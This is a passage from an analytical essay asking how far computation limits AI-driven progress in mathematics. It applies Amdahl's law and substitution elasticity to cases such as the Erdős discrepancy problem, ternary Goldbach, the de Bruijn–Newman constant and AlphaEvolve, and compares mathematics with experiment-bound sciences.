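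Forecasters borrow values from each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses σ = 0.61, taken from an Epoch model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Its σ describes how well one research task replaces another. Applied to mathematics with a 5% weight, 0.61 would give a ceiling of 108 and a gain of 37 at A = 100. The full range would put the ceiling anywhere from 1 to more than 2 million.

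### What an estimate for mathematics would need

None of this work estimates σ for mathematics, and it isn't clear that anyone has tried. Applying Whitfill and Wu's method would require data on hours of thinking, core-hours of calculating and the price of each, for many research groups over many years. The prices are the main difficulty, because mathematicians often pay nothing for computing and wait for it instead, as Lam's group did for its Cray time, so the dollar price doesn't reflect how scarce the time was. An AI company could do better, because it knows how many tokens and how much processor time its system used on each problem.

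The disagreement between total computing and near-frontier experiments would have a parallel in mathematics, where computing can be measured in core-hours or in cases settled. When each further case doubles the calculation, a thousand times as many core-hours settle only about ten more cases. Computing has therefore become plentiful in core-hours but has barely grown in cases, and the two measures would give different values of σ.

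The value of σ would also depend on whether Y counts answers to one question or results across a field. By switching to problems that need no calculation, a mathematician can add to the field's results with thought instead of calculation, even if no calculation-heavy problem has become easier to compute. So σ should be higher for a field than for a project.

An experiment would avoid the price problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing, with AI labour as a cheaper stand-in for people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would have to be very precise to reveal σ, because with equal weights on labour and computing, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.41 if it is 1.

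With a 5% weight, doubling the thinking is nearly useless as a test. Taking calculation away works much better, as the table shows.

| σ | Output if thinking doubles | Output if calculating falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 1.93 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.91 |

The last column is the gain at A = 100 from the first table, divided by 100. In the formula, multiplying both inputs by 100 multiplies output by 100. So today's thinking with a hundredth of today's calculating produces a hundredth of what a hundred times the thinking would produce with today's calculating. Researchers could learn what a hundredfold increase in thinking would do by cutting their calculating to a hundredth, without having a system that thinks a hundred times as much.

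The 200 randomly chosen conjectures that Jenne and colleagues gave to OpenAI's models would suit such a trial. The models proposed solutions to 125. If calculation had a weight of 5% in that work, the same models with a hundredth of the processor time should solve about 21 at σ = 0.5, 99 at σ = 1 and 114 at σ = 2. Chance would move these counts by about seven, so the trial could easily distinguish σ = 0.5 from σ = 1, but barely σ = 1 from σ = 2. It would still measure only short-run substitution, because a model cut off from its tools for a few hours has no time to develop new methods. It also would not capture any duplicated work among a hundred times as many thinkers.

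### Small changes and large ones

Davidson points out that most estimates of σ come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while forecasts apply those estimates to changes of many orders of magnitude. No one has tested the CES formula over such a range, and economists chose it largely for convenience. A constructed example shows that a value of σ estimated from small changes can be badly misleading when applied to large ones.

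Suppose a mathematician spends 5% of the year on calculation. The calculations that take up 4% of the year have shortcuts, but finding a shortcut takes ten times as long as running the calculation. The calculations that take up the other 1% have no shortcut. Today the mathematician therefore runs all the calculations, and will keep doing so until thinking is ten times faster.

| Thinking speed-up (A) | Speed-up if nothing is replaced | Speed-up with shortcuts |
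|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 42.6 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 88.1 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100 |

At A = 100, the original thinking takes 0.95% of a year, the shortcuts take 0.4% and the irreducible calculations take 1%, for a total of 2.35% and a speed-up of 42.6. Someone who studied this mathematician while AI merely doubled the speed of thinking would see no substitution and would predict a ceiling of 20, when the true ceiling is 100. Someone who studied the range from A = 10 to A = 100 would see ideas replacing calculations and might expect that to continue. But once the shortcuts are in use, no replaceable calculations remain, and the last 1% sets the limit.

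No single value of σ describes this mathematician. The speed-up depends on how many calculations have a shortcut and how much thought each shortcut requires. The best evidence on both comes from past cases in which mathematicians found shortcuts.

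## Cases in which thought replaced computation, or computation replaced thought

### The Erdős discrepancy problem

In the 1930s Paul Erdős asked how evenly anyone can balance an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s. For each positive whole number d, adding up every dth term of the sequence gives a running total. The discrepancy is the furthest any of these totals gets from zero. Erdős conjectured that no infinite sequence has a finite discrepancy.

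A discrepancy of 1 can be ruled out by hand for sequences of 12 terms, each +1 or −1. If the running total of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −1 and 1 for every d, then terms d and 2d must cancel, and so must terms 3d and 4d. Suppose term 1 is +1. Then term 2 is −1, term 4 is +1 (d = 2) and term 3 is −1 (d = 1). Term 6 is therefore +1 (d = 3), term 5 is −1 (d = 1), term 10 is +1 (d = 5) and term 9 is −1 (d = 1). Term 12 must now cancel term 9 when d = 3, which makes it +1, and term 6 when d = 6, which makes it −1. This is a contradiction, so no sequence of 12 terms has discrepancy 1.

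A bound of 2 is far harder. In 2010 the Polymath project, a series of open online collaborations that Timothy Gowers had started the year before, found a sequence of 1,124 terms with discrepancy 2. Its participants doubted that a computer search could settle whether such sequences go on forever. Konev and Lisitsa settled it in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture* (2014), using SAT solvers on desktop computers. One solver found a sequence of 1,160 terms in about 800 seconds. Another took about 21,500 seconds, or six hours, to produce a 13-gigabyte proof that none of the more than 10^349 sequences of 1,161 terms works.

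The same method stalled at a bound of 3. The solver found a sequence of 13,000 terms in just over three days, but runs for 14,000 and 16,000 terms had given no answer after 18 and 26 days. A later version of the work gave sequences of more than 130,000 terms, so a proof by search would have to start beyond that length. This method could not cover every bound, because there are infinitely many.

*SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) reports that Terence Tao proved the whole conjecture in 2015, the year after the SAT proof. He built on Polymath's reduction of the problem to sequences with a multiplicative structure, in which term 6, for example, is the product of terms 2 and 3. A new theorem about such sequences let him rule them out. His proof needs no computer and covers every bound.

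But the SAT proof shows that 1,160 is the longest possible length for a bound of 2, which Tao's proof doesn't. It took six hours on a cheap computer and came about a year before the general proof, though no amount of computing could have proved the full conjecture. Computation still helped with the general proof, because the long sequences that Polymath found by computer had a visible multiplicative pattern, which led its participants towards the reduction that Tao used.

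### The three-prime Goldbach problem

The ternary Goldbach conjecture says that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved it for all sufficiently large odd numbers. An early estimate of the threshold had more than 6.8 million digits. Mathematicians lowered it to about 10^43,000 in 1989 and about 10^1346 in 2002. That left every odd number below the threshold for computers to check.

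Computers have confirmed that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10^18 is the sum of two primes. To show that every odd number from 7 up to some limit is the sum of three primes, it is enough to find a ladder of primes up to that limit, each less than 4 × 10^18 above the last. Each odd number in that range is then a prime plus an even number that has already been checked. A ladder up to 10^27 needs about 250 million primes, but one up to 10^1346 needs about 10^1327, which is far too many to compute. Even a trillion times as much computing power would add only 12 to the exponent a computer can reach.

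Harald Helfgott's proof, announced in 2013, used better analysis to reduce the exponent by more than 1,300. It works for every odd number from about 10^27 up, and computers can handle the rest. His paper *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (2013) also gives a way to cover the small cases without building a ladder of primes, using the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. If a computer has checked that the zeros up to some height satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, then primes can't be too far apart up to a certain size.

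| Zeros checked up to height | Covers odd numbers up to |
|---|---|
| 3.06 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 2.42 × 10^11 | 6.2 × 10^28 |
| 2.44 × 10^12 | 5.9 × 10^29 |

Helfgott's analysis for large numbers also needed computation. *Major arcs for Goldbach's problem* (2013) relies on David Platt's check of the zeros of a large family of functions, related to the zeta function, that describe how primes are distributed in arithmetic progressions. Platt covered every odd modulus up to 300,000 and every even one up to 400,000. Here thought replaced an impossible calculation with some that a university cluster could finish.

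A stronger theorem can remove even those. In 1997 Jean-Marc Deshouillers, Gove Effinger, Herman te Riele and Dmitrii Zinoviev proved the ternary conjecture assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with a computer check only up to 10^20. Hindustan Times reported that Alpöge said his method for the Riemann hypothesis also proves the generalized version. If he is right, the 1997 argument is a complete proof, and Platt's check of the related functions is no longer needed for this theorem.

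### Trading verified zeros for a better bound

The de Bruijn–Newman constant, Λ, shows most clearly how thought and calculation trade against each other, because mathematicians worked out in advance how much of one could replace the other. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function in a certain vertical strip lie on the strip's centre line. Turning the strip on its side and rescaling it makes the centre line the real line, and the hypothesis is then that a certain function, H₀, has only real zeros.

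In 1950 Nicolaas de Bruijn studied a family of functions H_t that starts from H₀ and changes with a "time" t according to an equation for heat flow run backwards. As t grows, zeros off the real line move towards it in pairs, and once all the zeros are real they stay real. Λ is the time at which they all become real, so the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Λ ≤ 0. Charles Newman conjectured that Λ ≥ 0, which would mean that the hypothesis, if true, is only "barely so" (*Analytic Number Theory Exponent Database*). Rodgers and Tao (2018) proved his conjecture in *The De Bruijn-Newman constant is non-negative*.

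Upper bounds on Λ were harder to improve. De Bruijn showed that Λ is at most 1/2, and almost sixty years later three mathematicians showed that it is strictly less than 1/2. Polymath (2019), in *Effective approximation of heat flow evolution of the Riemann ξ function*, then gave a method for turning a finite check of zeros into a bound. The method requires three conditions to hold for a chosen time t₀, distance y₀ from the real line, and position X along it.

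1. At time 0, there are no zeros to the left of X that are further than y₀ from the real line. A computer check of the Riemann hypothesis up to height X/2 guarantees this.
2. At time t₀, there are no zeros to the right of X that are further than y₀ from the line. Far out, a formula proves this, and a computer covers the rest.
3. Between time 0 and time t₀, no zero crosses a narrow barrier at X. A computer checks this too.

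Together the conditions imply that at time t₀ every zero, on either side of X, is within y₀ of the real line. De Bruijn proved that such zeros all reach the line within a further time of y₀²/2, so Λ is at most t₀ + y₀²/2.

Polymath chose t₀ = 0.2 and y₀ = 0.2, which gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. The first condition required checking zeros up to a height of about 3 × 10^10, and Platt had already published that check for other purposes. The new theory, with some extra computing for the other two conditions, lowered the bound by 0.28 without checking more zeros.

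The next reduction in the upper bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant took much more calculation. In *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12*, Platt and Trudgian (2020) used about 7.5 million core-hours to check more than 12 trillion zeros, roughly a hundred times as many as before. Polymath had already published a table of the bounds that would follow from checks at greater heights, so the new check immediately lowered the bound from 0.22 to 0.2.

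The table below multiplies the heights from Polymath by Platt and Trudgian's average computing time per unit of height. It assumes that computing time grows in proportion to height, which is slightly optimistic.

| Bound on Λ | Height needed | Core-hours | Time on 100,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 6 million | 3 days |
| 0.19 | 10^13 | 25 million | 10 days |
| 0.18 | 3 × 10^13 | 75 million | 1 month |
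| 0.15 | 3.5 × 10^15 | 9 billion | 10 years |
| 0.12 | 4.5 × 10^18 | 11 trillion | 13,000 years |
| 0.10 | 4.5 × 10^21 | 11 quadrillion | 13 million years |

Lowering the bound from 0.20 to 0.19 would have needed about another 17.5 million core-hours. At 4 cents each, that is about $700,000, which a large institution could pay. Halving the bound from 0.20 to 0.10 would multiply the required height by 1.8 billion, and halving it again to 0.05 would need a height of around 10^40 if the pattern continued.

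Polymath also gave a heuristic argument that nobody could do much better along these lines. Suppose the hypothesis fails at some height T, so that a zero there starts well away from the line. About log T other zeros lie within a fixed distance of it and push it towards the line at a speed of about log T, so it takes a time of about 1/log T to arrive. Until somebody rules out such a zero at height T, Λ could be as large as roughly 1/log T. Halving the bound therefore requires doubling log T, which means squaring T. Polymath thought that only a major breakthrough could change this, such as a massive expansion of the known zero-free region or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

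Both arrived in the autumn of 2026. The zero-free strip in OpenAI's October release is an expansion of that kind, and Alpöge's proof came about six weeks later. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, he worked on it with Claude for six weeks. Hindustan Times reported that his argument adapts Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

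The proof of the hypothesis, which has been checked in Lean, implies that Λ is at most 0. Rodgers and Tao had already shown that Λ is at least 0, so it is exactly 0. Checking zeros could not have shown this, because a check up to any finite height leaves an upper bound above 0. Each row of the table gives only part of the answer, and the whole answer would have required infinite computation.

The proof also replaces some other uses of the calculation. Platt and Trudgian had used their height to show that a sharp estimate for the number of primes up to x holds for x between 2,657 and about 2 × 10^25. The Riemann hypothesis gives the same estimate for every larger x as well. Mathematicians who want to know where on the line particular zeros lie still have to compute them.

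Someone applying Amdahl's law to work on Λ in 2020 would have measured a computational share of 7.5 million core-hours, with a cost that grew exponentially, and might have called it irreducible. Six years later a proof made the whole calculation unnecessary. But that proof required solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which nobody would have attempted just to save $700,000.

### Many cheap trials for each expensive idea

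Mathematicians also do the opposite and use calculation because they lack a good idea. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this systematically. A language model writes and rewrites short programs, another program scores their output, and the best programs go back to the model as starting points for the next round.

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Most asked for an object, such as an arrangement of points, that is as good as possible by some measure. A model call takes much more time and compute than testing a candidate. In search mode, the model therefore wrote programs that searched for an object within a fixed time, rather than programs that produced one directly, so one model call led to many quick tests.

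Suppose a model takes a minute to write a program that tests 100,000 candidates a second for 1,000 seconds. One model call then leads to 100 million trials. Proposing that many candidates itself, at a minute each, would take the model 190 years. Since the program does the testing, each of the model's guesses about how to search only has to be slightly better than the last.

Calculation takes 94% of the time in this example, so a model that thinks infinitely fast would make each round only 1.06 times faster. That limit is much lower than for any project in which people do the thinking. But the designers chose the 1,000 seconds. If the model became a hundred times faster, they could shorten the searches and try more programs, or run the programs on many machines at once. The share is high because of the price of a model call at the time, and treating it as a property of the problems would make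 Amdahl's formula misleading.

The system matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it for several. In some cases it also used solutions for a few sizes of a problem to find a formula for all sizes. For one of these, on sets in finite fields that contain a line in every direction, other AI tools then proved the formula correct. In these cases the search supplied an idea that a person would otherwise have had to think of, but for most of the problems it produced a good example without an explanation.

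### Problems that needed both

In some projects neither thought nor computation could have replaced the other. One example is the Kervaire invariant problem, which is to find the dimensions in which a smooth shape can have a Kervaire invariant of 1. For shapes of a certain type, the invariant is 0 if mathematicians can turn the shape into a sphere by cutting pieces out and gluing others in, and 1 if they can't. By 2009 they knew that an invariant of 1 occurs in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, and in no other dimension except possibly 126.

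Weinan Lin, Guozhen Wang and Zhouli Xu showed in 2024 that manifolds of Kervaire invariant one exist in dimension 126. They had to prove that one entry in an enormous algebraic table survives a long series of steps, each of which might cancel it. Lin's programs calculated the table and worked out what known results implied for it. This excluded nearly all of the roughly one hundred ways the entry might have cancelled, and the three mathematicians ruled out the last few by theoretical argument.

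Even with infinitely fast thinking, the table would still have needed calculating, unless somebody had found a completely different proof. The last few cases would have needed an argument even with unlimited computing, because the programs could draw conclusions only from relations they already had. In the economists' terms, σ was low for this proof, though that judgement applies to only one method.

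In April 2026, a team at Carnegie Mellon University solved an open problem in Ramsey theory with SAT solvers, code that language models had written, and formal verification, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The solvers search the cases, the models save people the work of writing the programs, and formal verification makes it safe to rely on code that no person has read closely.

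Every calculation needs some thinking first, because someone has to put the problem into a form that a machine can handle. When AI makes that step faster, mathematicians will probably run calculations they would once have skipped, an effect that the simple version of Amdahl's law leaves out. In October 2025 Tao had ChatGPT calculate some values for a problem and write the code, and The Decoder reports that this saved him several hours. If many mathematicians do the same, the total amount of calculation will rise, even for problems where faster thinking could have reduced it.

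In 2000, Gowers predicted a golden age in which computers would do the routine work and mathematicians would concentrate on deeper ideas. The Carnegie Mellon team wrote that it had begun. Gowers also expected it to be short, because computers would become good at proving theorems as well. After the autumn of 2026, his prediction that it would be short looks at least as good as his prediction that it would happen.

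### Thought that makes calculation cheaper

Often the best use of an idea is to make a calculation faster without removing it. In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider measured how much such ideas had mattered for SAT solvers by running twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on twenty-year-old computers. They found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. This is a large effect, because hardware improved very quickly over those two decades, and people did the thinking behind the algorithms at ordinary human speed.

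The simplest method of evaluating the zeta function at height T takes about T steps. The Riemann–Siegel formula takes about √T, which makes it about 10,000 times faster near the billionth zero. In the 1980s Andrew Odlyzko and Arnold Schönhage found a way to compute about √T neighbouring zeros in roughly the time it takes to compute one. Odlyzko and te Riele used the zeros to refute a nineteenth-century conjecture that would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, and they credited better algorithms more than computing power, according to *Watching Over the Zeroes* (2018).

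Platt and Trudgian compare three large computations by how much of the centre line each one covered per gigahertz-hour, which is one hour on a processor that runs at one gigahertz.

| Computation | Length of line per gigahertz-hour | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Wedeniwski, 2003 | 3,800 | Riemann–Siegel formula |
| Gourdon, 2004 | 80,000,000 | Many zeros at once, ordinary arithmetic |
| Platt and Trudgian, 2020 | 110,000 | Many zeros at once, rigorous arithmetic |

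Gourdon's method was about 21,000 times as fast as Wedeniwski's, though the two computations were only about a year apart. Platt and Trudgian's later computation was 725 times slower than Gourdon's by choice, because they tracked every rounding error, so that the result would count as a proof, and sampled the function more densely. At Gourdon's speed, extending the verification to a height of 10^13 would have taken about 35,000 core-hours instead of 25 million. The amount of calculation a theorem needs therefore depends partly on the standard of certainty mathematicians require. An idea that made rigorous arithmetic as fast as ordinary arithmetic would have been worth hundreds of clusters.

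Not all faster methods help in practice, and matrix multiplication is a well-known example. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and the school method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A large matrix can be split repeatedly into four blocks, and each level of splitting saves another eighth of the multiplications, which brings the total down to about n^2.81. Programs use Strassen's method for large matrices, but for small ones the extra additions cancel the benefit.

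Theorists have since tried to find the smallest possible exponent. *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) explains that it can't be below 2, because writing down the answer already takes n² steps. The article reports a record of about 2.37286, set by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, which is about four millionths lower than the previous one. Even with no overhead, that improvement would save 0.006% of the work on matrices with a million rows.

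OpenAI's October 2026 release lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. The exponent describes only how the work grows with n, the number of rows, and leaves out a constant multiplier. If the multiplier were 1, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows would take 10^9 steps instead of the school method's 10^12. If it were 10^12, the new method would catch up with the school method only when n^0.75 reached 10^12, at n = 10^16. A matrix of that size has 10^32 entries, far more than all the computers on Earth could store. This second multiplier is invented, but records of this kind typically have very large ones, and theorists analyse the methods without running them.

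The October proof gives no algorithm to run, and a summary of the release quoted by the newsletter thezvi says nobody has yet found a case in which the result makes matrix multiplication faster in practice. The summary says the same of a new result on multiplying whole numbers. The proof of the previous record for whole numbers, from 2019, applies only to numbers with more digits than anyone could write down. Complexity theorists generally don't expect early practical use from results like these, but it could come later, because a proof that a better method exists gives people a reason to look for a usable one.

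A usable faster algorithm for matrix multiplication would speed up language models, whose work is mostly matrix multiplication. It would barely affect SAT solvers, which do almost none, so the computational share of a project that relies on them would rise. Faster SAT solvers would lower that share. Whether AI can escape Amdahl's limit by discovering faster algorithms therefore depends on which algorithms it improves.

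### The cases that nobody records

People remember these cases because something worked. Mathematicians rarely record the times they looked for a way around a calculation, gave up, and ran it, so a list of successes can't show how often thought replaces calculation.

The best-known computer proofs, from the four-colour theorem of 1976 to the fifth busy beaver number of 2024, are a fairer sample in one respect, because they became famous for their calculations and not for what happened afterwards. Seven of them (leaving out the formal check of Kepler's conjecture, which re-proved the same result) have been around for a combined total of about 138 years, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has found a proof of any of the seven that avoids heavy calculation. In the 1990s a new proof of the four-colour theorem cut the number of arrangements from nearly 2,000 to 633, but a computer still had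 to check them.

If each such proof had a constant chance per year of losing its calculation, zero cases in 138 years would suggest that the chance was at most about 2% a year. But few people were trying in that period, since a second proof of a theorem earns little credit and some mathematicians who dislike computer proofs avoid the subject altogether. If the rate was even 1% a year, AI systems making a hundred times the effort could remove most of these calculations within a few years. We can't tell from the sample whether the rate was closer to 1% or to zero.

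Most of the seven cases concern one particular fact, such as the exact point at which a pattern becomes unavoidable. The number 1,160 in the discrepancy problem is such a fact, and Tao's proof did not replace the calculation behind it. Thought replaced computation most successfully where the calculation had been a substitute for a general theorem. Checked zeros had substituted for the Riemann hypothesis, and separate bounds for the Erdős conjecture. Generality makes a shortcut more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since the four-colour theorem and Kepler's conjecture are also general and still need their calculations.

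Reports from AI companies have the same gap. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had also tried other major problems without success (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Brown didn't say whether the model had run out of ideas or couldn't finish a calculation. The AlphaEvolve paper is more useful here because it covers all 67 problems, including those on which the system only equalled the known record.

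Human mathematicians occasionally mention a chance to replace computation with thought that they didn't take. Platt and Trudgian's final height was well above what Polymath's table requires for a bound of 0.20 and well below what it requires for 0.19. They pointed out that a new analysis might get a few more decimals out of the zeros they had already checked, but wrote, "We have not pursued this." The analysis would have used thought instead of another 17.5 million core-hours, though for a smaller gain.

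## Computation in mathematics compared with experiment in empirical science

A mathematician can sometimes find an argument that avoids a long calculation, but an engineer with a new aircraft wing has to test it. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, uses Amdahl's law to put rough numbers on this difference. He sorts the things that slow a project down into five kinds: insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and money, and the work of showing that something is safe or correct. AI mainly speeds up the first two.

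He guesses that AI can help with only about 30% of what holds projects back in commercial aviation, because companies must still build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests, convince regulators and replace their fleets. The other 70% limits the overall speed-up to a factor of about 1.4. For pure mathematics he guesses 90%, which gives a limit of a factor of 10. The last row of the table uses the invented 5% from earlier examples.

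| Field | Share that stays slow | A = 10 | A = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | 70% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Pure mathematics, Duraisamy's guess | 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Pure mathematics if only a 5% calculation stays slow | 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

AI that thinks ten times faster would give aviation nearly all of its possible gain, and further improvement would add almost nothing.

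Duraisamy's 10% for mathematics isn't a computational share, because it covers everything that AI can't speed up. Practical experience in 2026 suggested a smaller gain than that share would allow. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimated that AI made its author about 50% more productive at mathematics. AI often did in minutes what used to take hours, but it was still poor at some steps. A speed-up of 1.5 means that the steps AI didn't help with took at most two thirds of the old working time, and most of that time was probably spent thinking rather than computing.

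Some people expect mathematics to escape the limits that experiments impose on other sciences. Their case has three premises.

1. Mathematical answers follow from axioms, so the world doesn't have to supply any information.
2. Money can hurry a calculation, but it can't hurry a cell, a patient or an eclipse.
3. The calculations that mathematicians need are small.

### Learning from a calculation

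A theoretical physicist argues in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that a valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like. A physical theory, however, can be consistent and elegant and still describe a universe that isn't ours. Newton's theory of gravity suggests that the Sun should bend passing starlight by about 0.87 arcseconds, and Einstein's gives twice that. Reasoning alone couldn't show which was right, so astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919.

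Mathematics seems not to need experiment. If a calculation can settle a question by running to the end, the record of that calculation is a proof of the answer. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms, but no calculation can settle those either.

No person or machine has time to deduce everything that follows from the axioms, so the result of a calculation can be as surprising as a measurement, and it can suggest ideas that nobody would otherwise have had. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture began this way around 1960, when Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used EDSAC 2, an early computer at Cambridge, to study elliptic curves. These are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. Some have infinitely many solutions in fractions and others have only a few, and it is hard to tell which is which.

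Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer counted solutions when only the remainder after division by a prime p matters. When p is 5, the equation y² = x³ − 2 has the solutions (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 0). Mathematicians add one more "at infinity", which makes the count N₅ = 6. N_p is usually close to p. If an equation has many solutions in fractions, we might expect N_p to be slightly above p more often than below it. So they multiplied the ratios N_p/p together for all the primes up to some limit x and checked whether the product grew as x increased.

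For the six primes from 5 to 19, the product is 2.9 for y² = x³ − 2, which has infinitely many solutions in fractions, and 1.2 for y² = x³ − x, which has only three. Six primes are too few to establish a pattern. The machine results suggested that the product grows like (log x)^r, where r is the curve's rank, roughly the number of independent solutions that generate all the others. For a curve of rank 1, going from primes below a thousand to primes below a million only doubles the product, so Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer needed a computer to see the pattern. Proving a refined version of it became one of the Millennium Prize problems.

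A more recent discovery came from data that other people had already computed. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had trained machine-learning programs that predicted the rank of an elliptic curve surprisingly well. In 2022 Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, tried to find out why. He took thousands of curves of similar complexity, averaged the difference p + 1 − N_p over all the curves of one rank, and plotted the average for each prime p. The averages rose and fell in regular waves, and the waves for rank 0 and rank 1 mirrored each other. No theory had predicted these waves, which the four named "murmurations" after the shapes that flocks of starlings make. By 2023 Nina Zubrilina had proved a formula for similar waves in a related family of objects.

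Calculated evidence can also mislead, as observations can. Gauss used tables of primes to guess a formula for the number of primes up to x. A later version, Li(x), slightly overestimates that number for every x that anyone has checked. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that Li(x) also underestimates it infinitely often. The first such case is probably near 10^316, far beyond the reach of any table.

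Limited reasoners do learn from calculation, and an AI mathematician will too, so the premise holds only in a weaker form. Mathematics, unlike physics, requires no information from outside, however much calculating people do in practice. A proof of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture would make the EDSAC calculations unnecessary as evidence for it, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would for many of the checked zeros, but no theoretical advance could have made the eclipse photographs unnecessary.

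### Buying speed

Biologists often have to wait for living things to grow or respond. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, writes that growing bacteria or other cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human studies often take years. Some of these experiments also have to be done in sequence because each depends on the results of the last.

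Money can shorten some of that waiting. The main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19 enrolled about 44,000 volunteers in 2020 and reported its final result once 170 of them had caught the disease. With ten times as many volunteers, it would have reached 170 cases about ten times sooner. But the two doses were three weeks apart, and the American regulator wanted a typical volunteer to be monitored for safety for at least two months after the second, so the trial would have taken at least about eleven weeks however many people enrolled.

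Calculations with a long chain of steps that must run in order also have a minimum duration. But long sequential processes are common in biology, while the large searches that mathematicians have relied on could mostly be divided efficiently among many machines.

A sceptic will answer that cost can limit a computation as strictly as time can. If the work in a search grows exponentially, buying more computers is no more practical than waiting longer.

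Thinking can lead to faster methods in both mathematics and biology. Amodei, for example, expects AI systems to find ways of learning from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. However, a biologist who makes that switch has to check the results against the slow animal experiments that the dish is meant to replace, while a mathematician who finds a shorter calculation can prove by thinking alone that it gives the same answer as the long one.

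Amodei is nevertheless optimistic about biology. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His evidence is that a small group of people made most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used for general gene editing.

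The tenfold speed-up Amodei describes is in throughput, the number of discoveries made each year. He argues that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so people can work on many at once. If each discovery had to be made ten times as fast, Amdahl's law would require experiments to take at most 10% of the time, the same figure that Duraisamy guessed for the slow part of pure mathematics. That would be hard to believe of a field in which experiments on mice take months. Suppose a discovery takes two years of thinking and three years of experiments. Infinitely fast thinking would make it only 1.7 times as fast, but a hundred laboratories working in parallel could still produce ten times as many discoveries a year as ten laboratories do, if each had someone good enough to run it. They would also need the extra equipment, as would the mathematicians who shared one machine.

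### The size of the calculations

The claim that mathematics needs only small calculations has the best quantitative support. For example, calculation took 3.4% of the elapsed time in the four-colour proof, and a typical October result took three hours of compute.

But people chose these problems, and Frank (2026) adds in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people gave the AI systems each problem along with the history of earlier work on it. That history includes calculation. For example, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture exists because of calculations on EDSAC, a computer at Cambridge, but if an AI system proved the conjecture, nobody would count EDSAC's hours as part of the project.

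The same thing happens on a much larger scale in the empirical sciences. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does in seconds what used to take a doctoral thesis. Duraisamy estimates that it learned from data that had taken perhaps 100,000 years of doctoral work to collect. Weather-forecasting models, another of his examples, learned from 50 years of simulators and sensor readings. An AI system can look as quick in biology as in mathematics when the data it needs already exist, but it slows down when nobody has collected them.

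Mathematics can replace its data more easily than empirical science can. EDSAC 2 ran at roughly ten or twenty thousand operations a second, so a laptop could repeat a year of its work in minutes. Repeating 100,000 years of protein work would still take many people and laboratories.

The supply of good conjectures may matter more than the supply of data. An essay in the online magazine Defector about the Riemann proof describes high-quality conjectures as a limited resource. New ones appear because mathematicians who struggle with one problem notice the next. If AI systems use up the existing conjectures quickly, more of the work will be finding new ones, and calculation has often been a good way to do that. The computational share could then rise even if no problem became harder.

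The known conjectures found by calculation needed very little machine time by present standards. Pozdnyakov, for example, made a plot from an existing database. But this evidence is biased, because until recently people could only notice patterns in calculations they had the computing power to run, so a pattern that shows up only after a billion core-hours would be missing from the record.

The best reply to the objection about choice is that mathematicians can switch to problems that need less calculation, whereas a doctor who wants to know whether a drug is safe has to test it on patients. The premise is therefore more reliable for mathematics as a whole than for any particular problem.

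### Amodei's five factors

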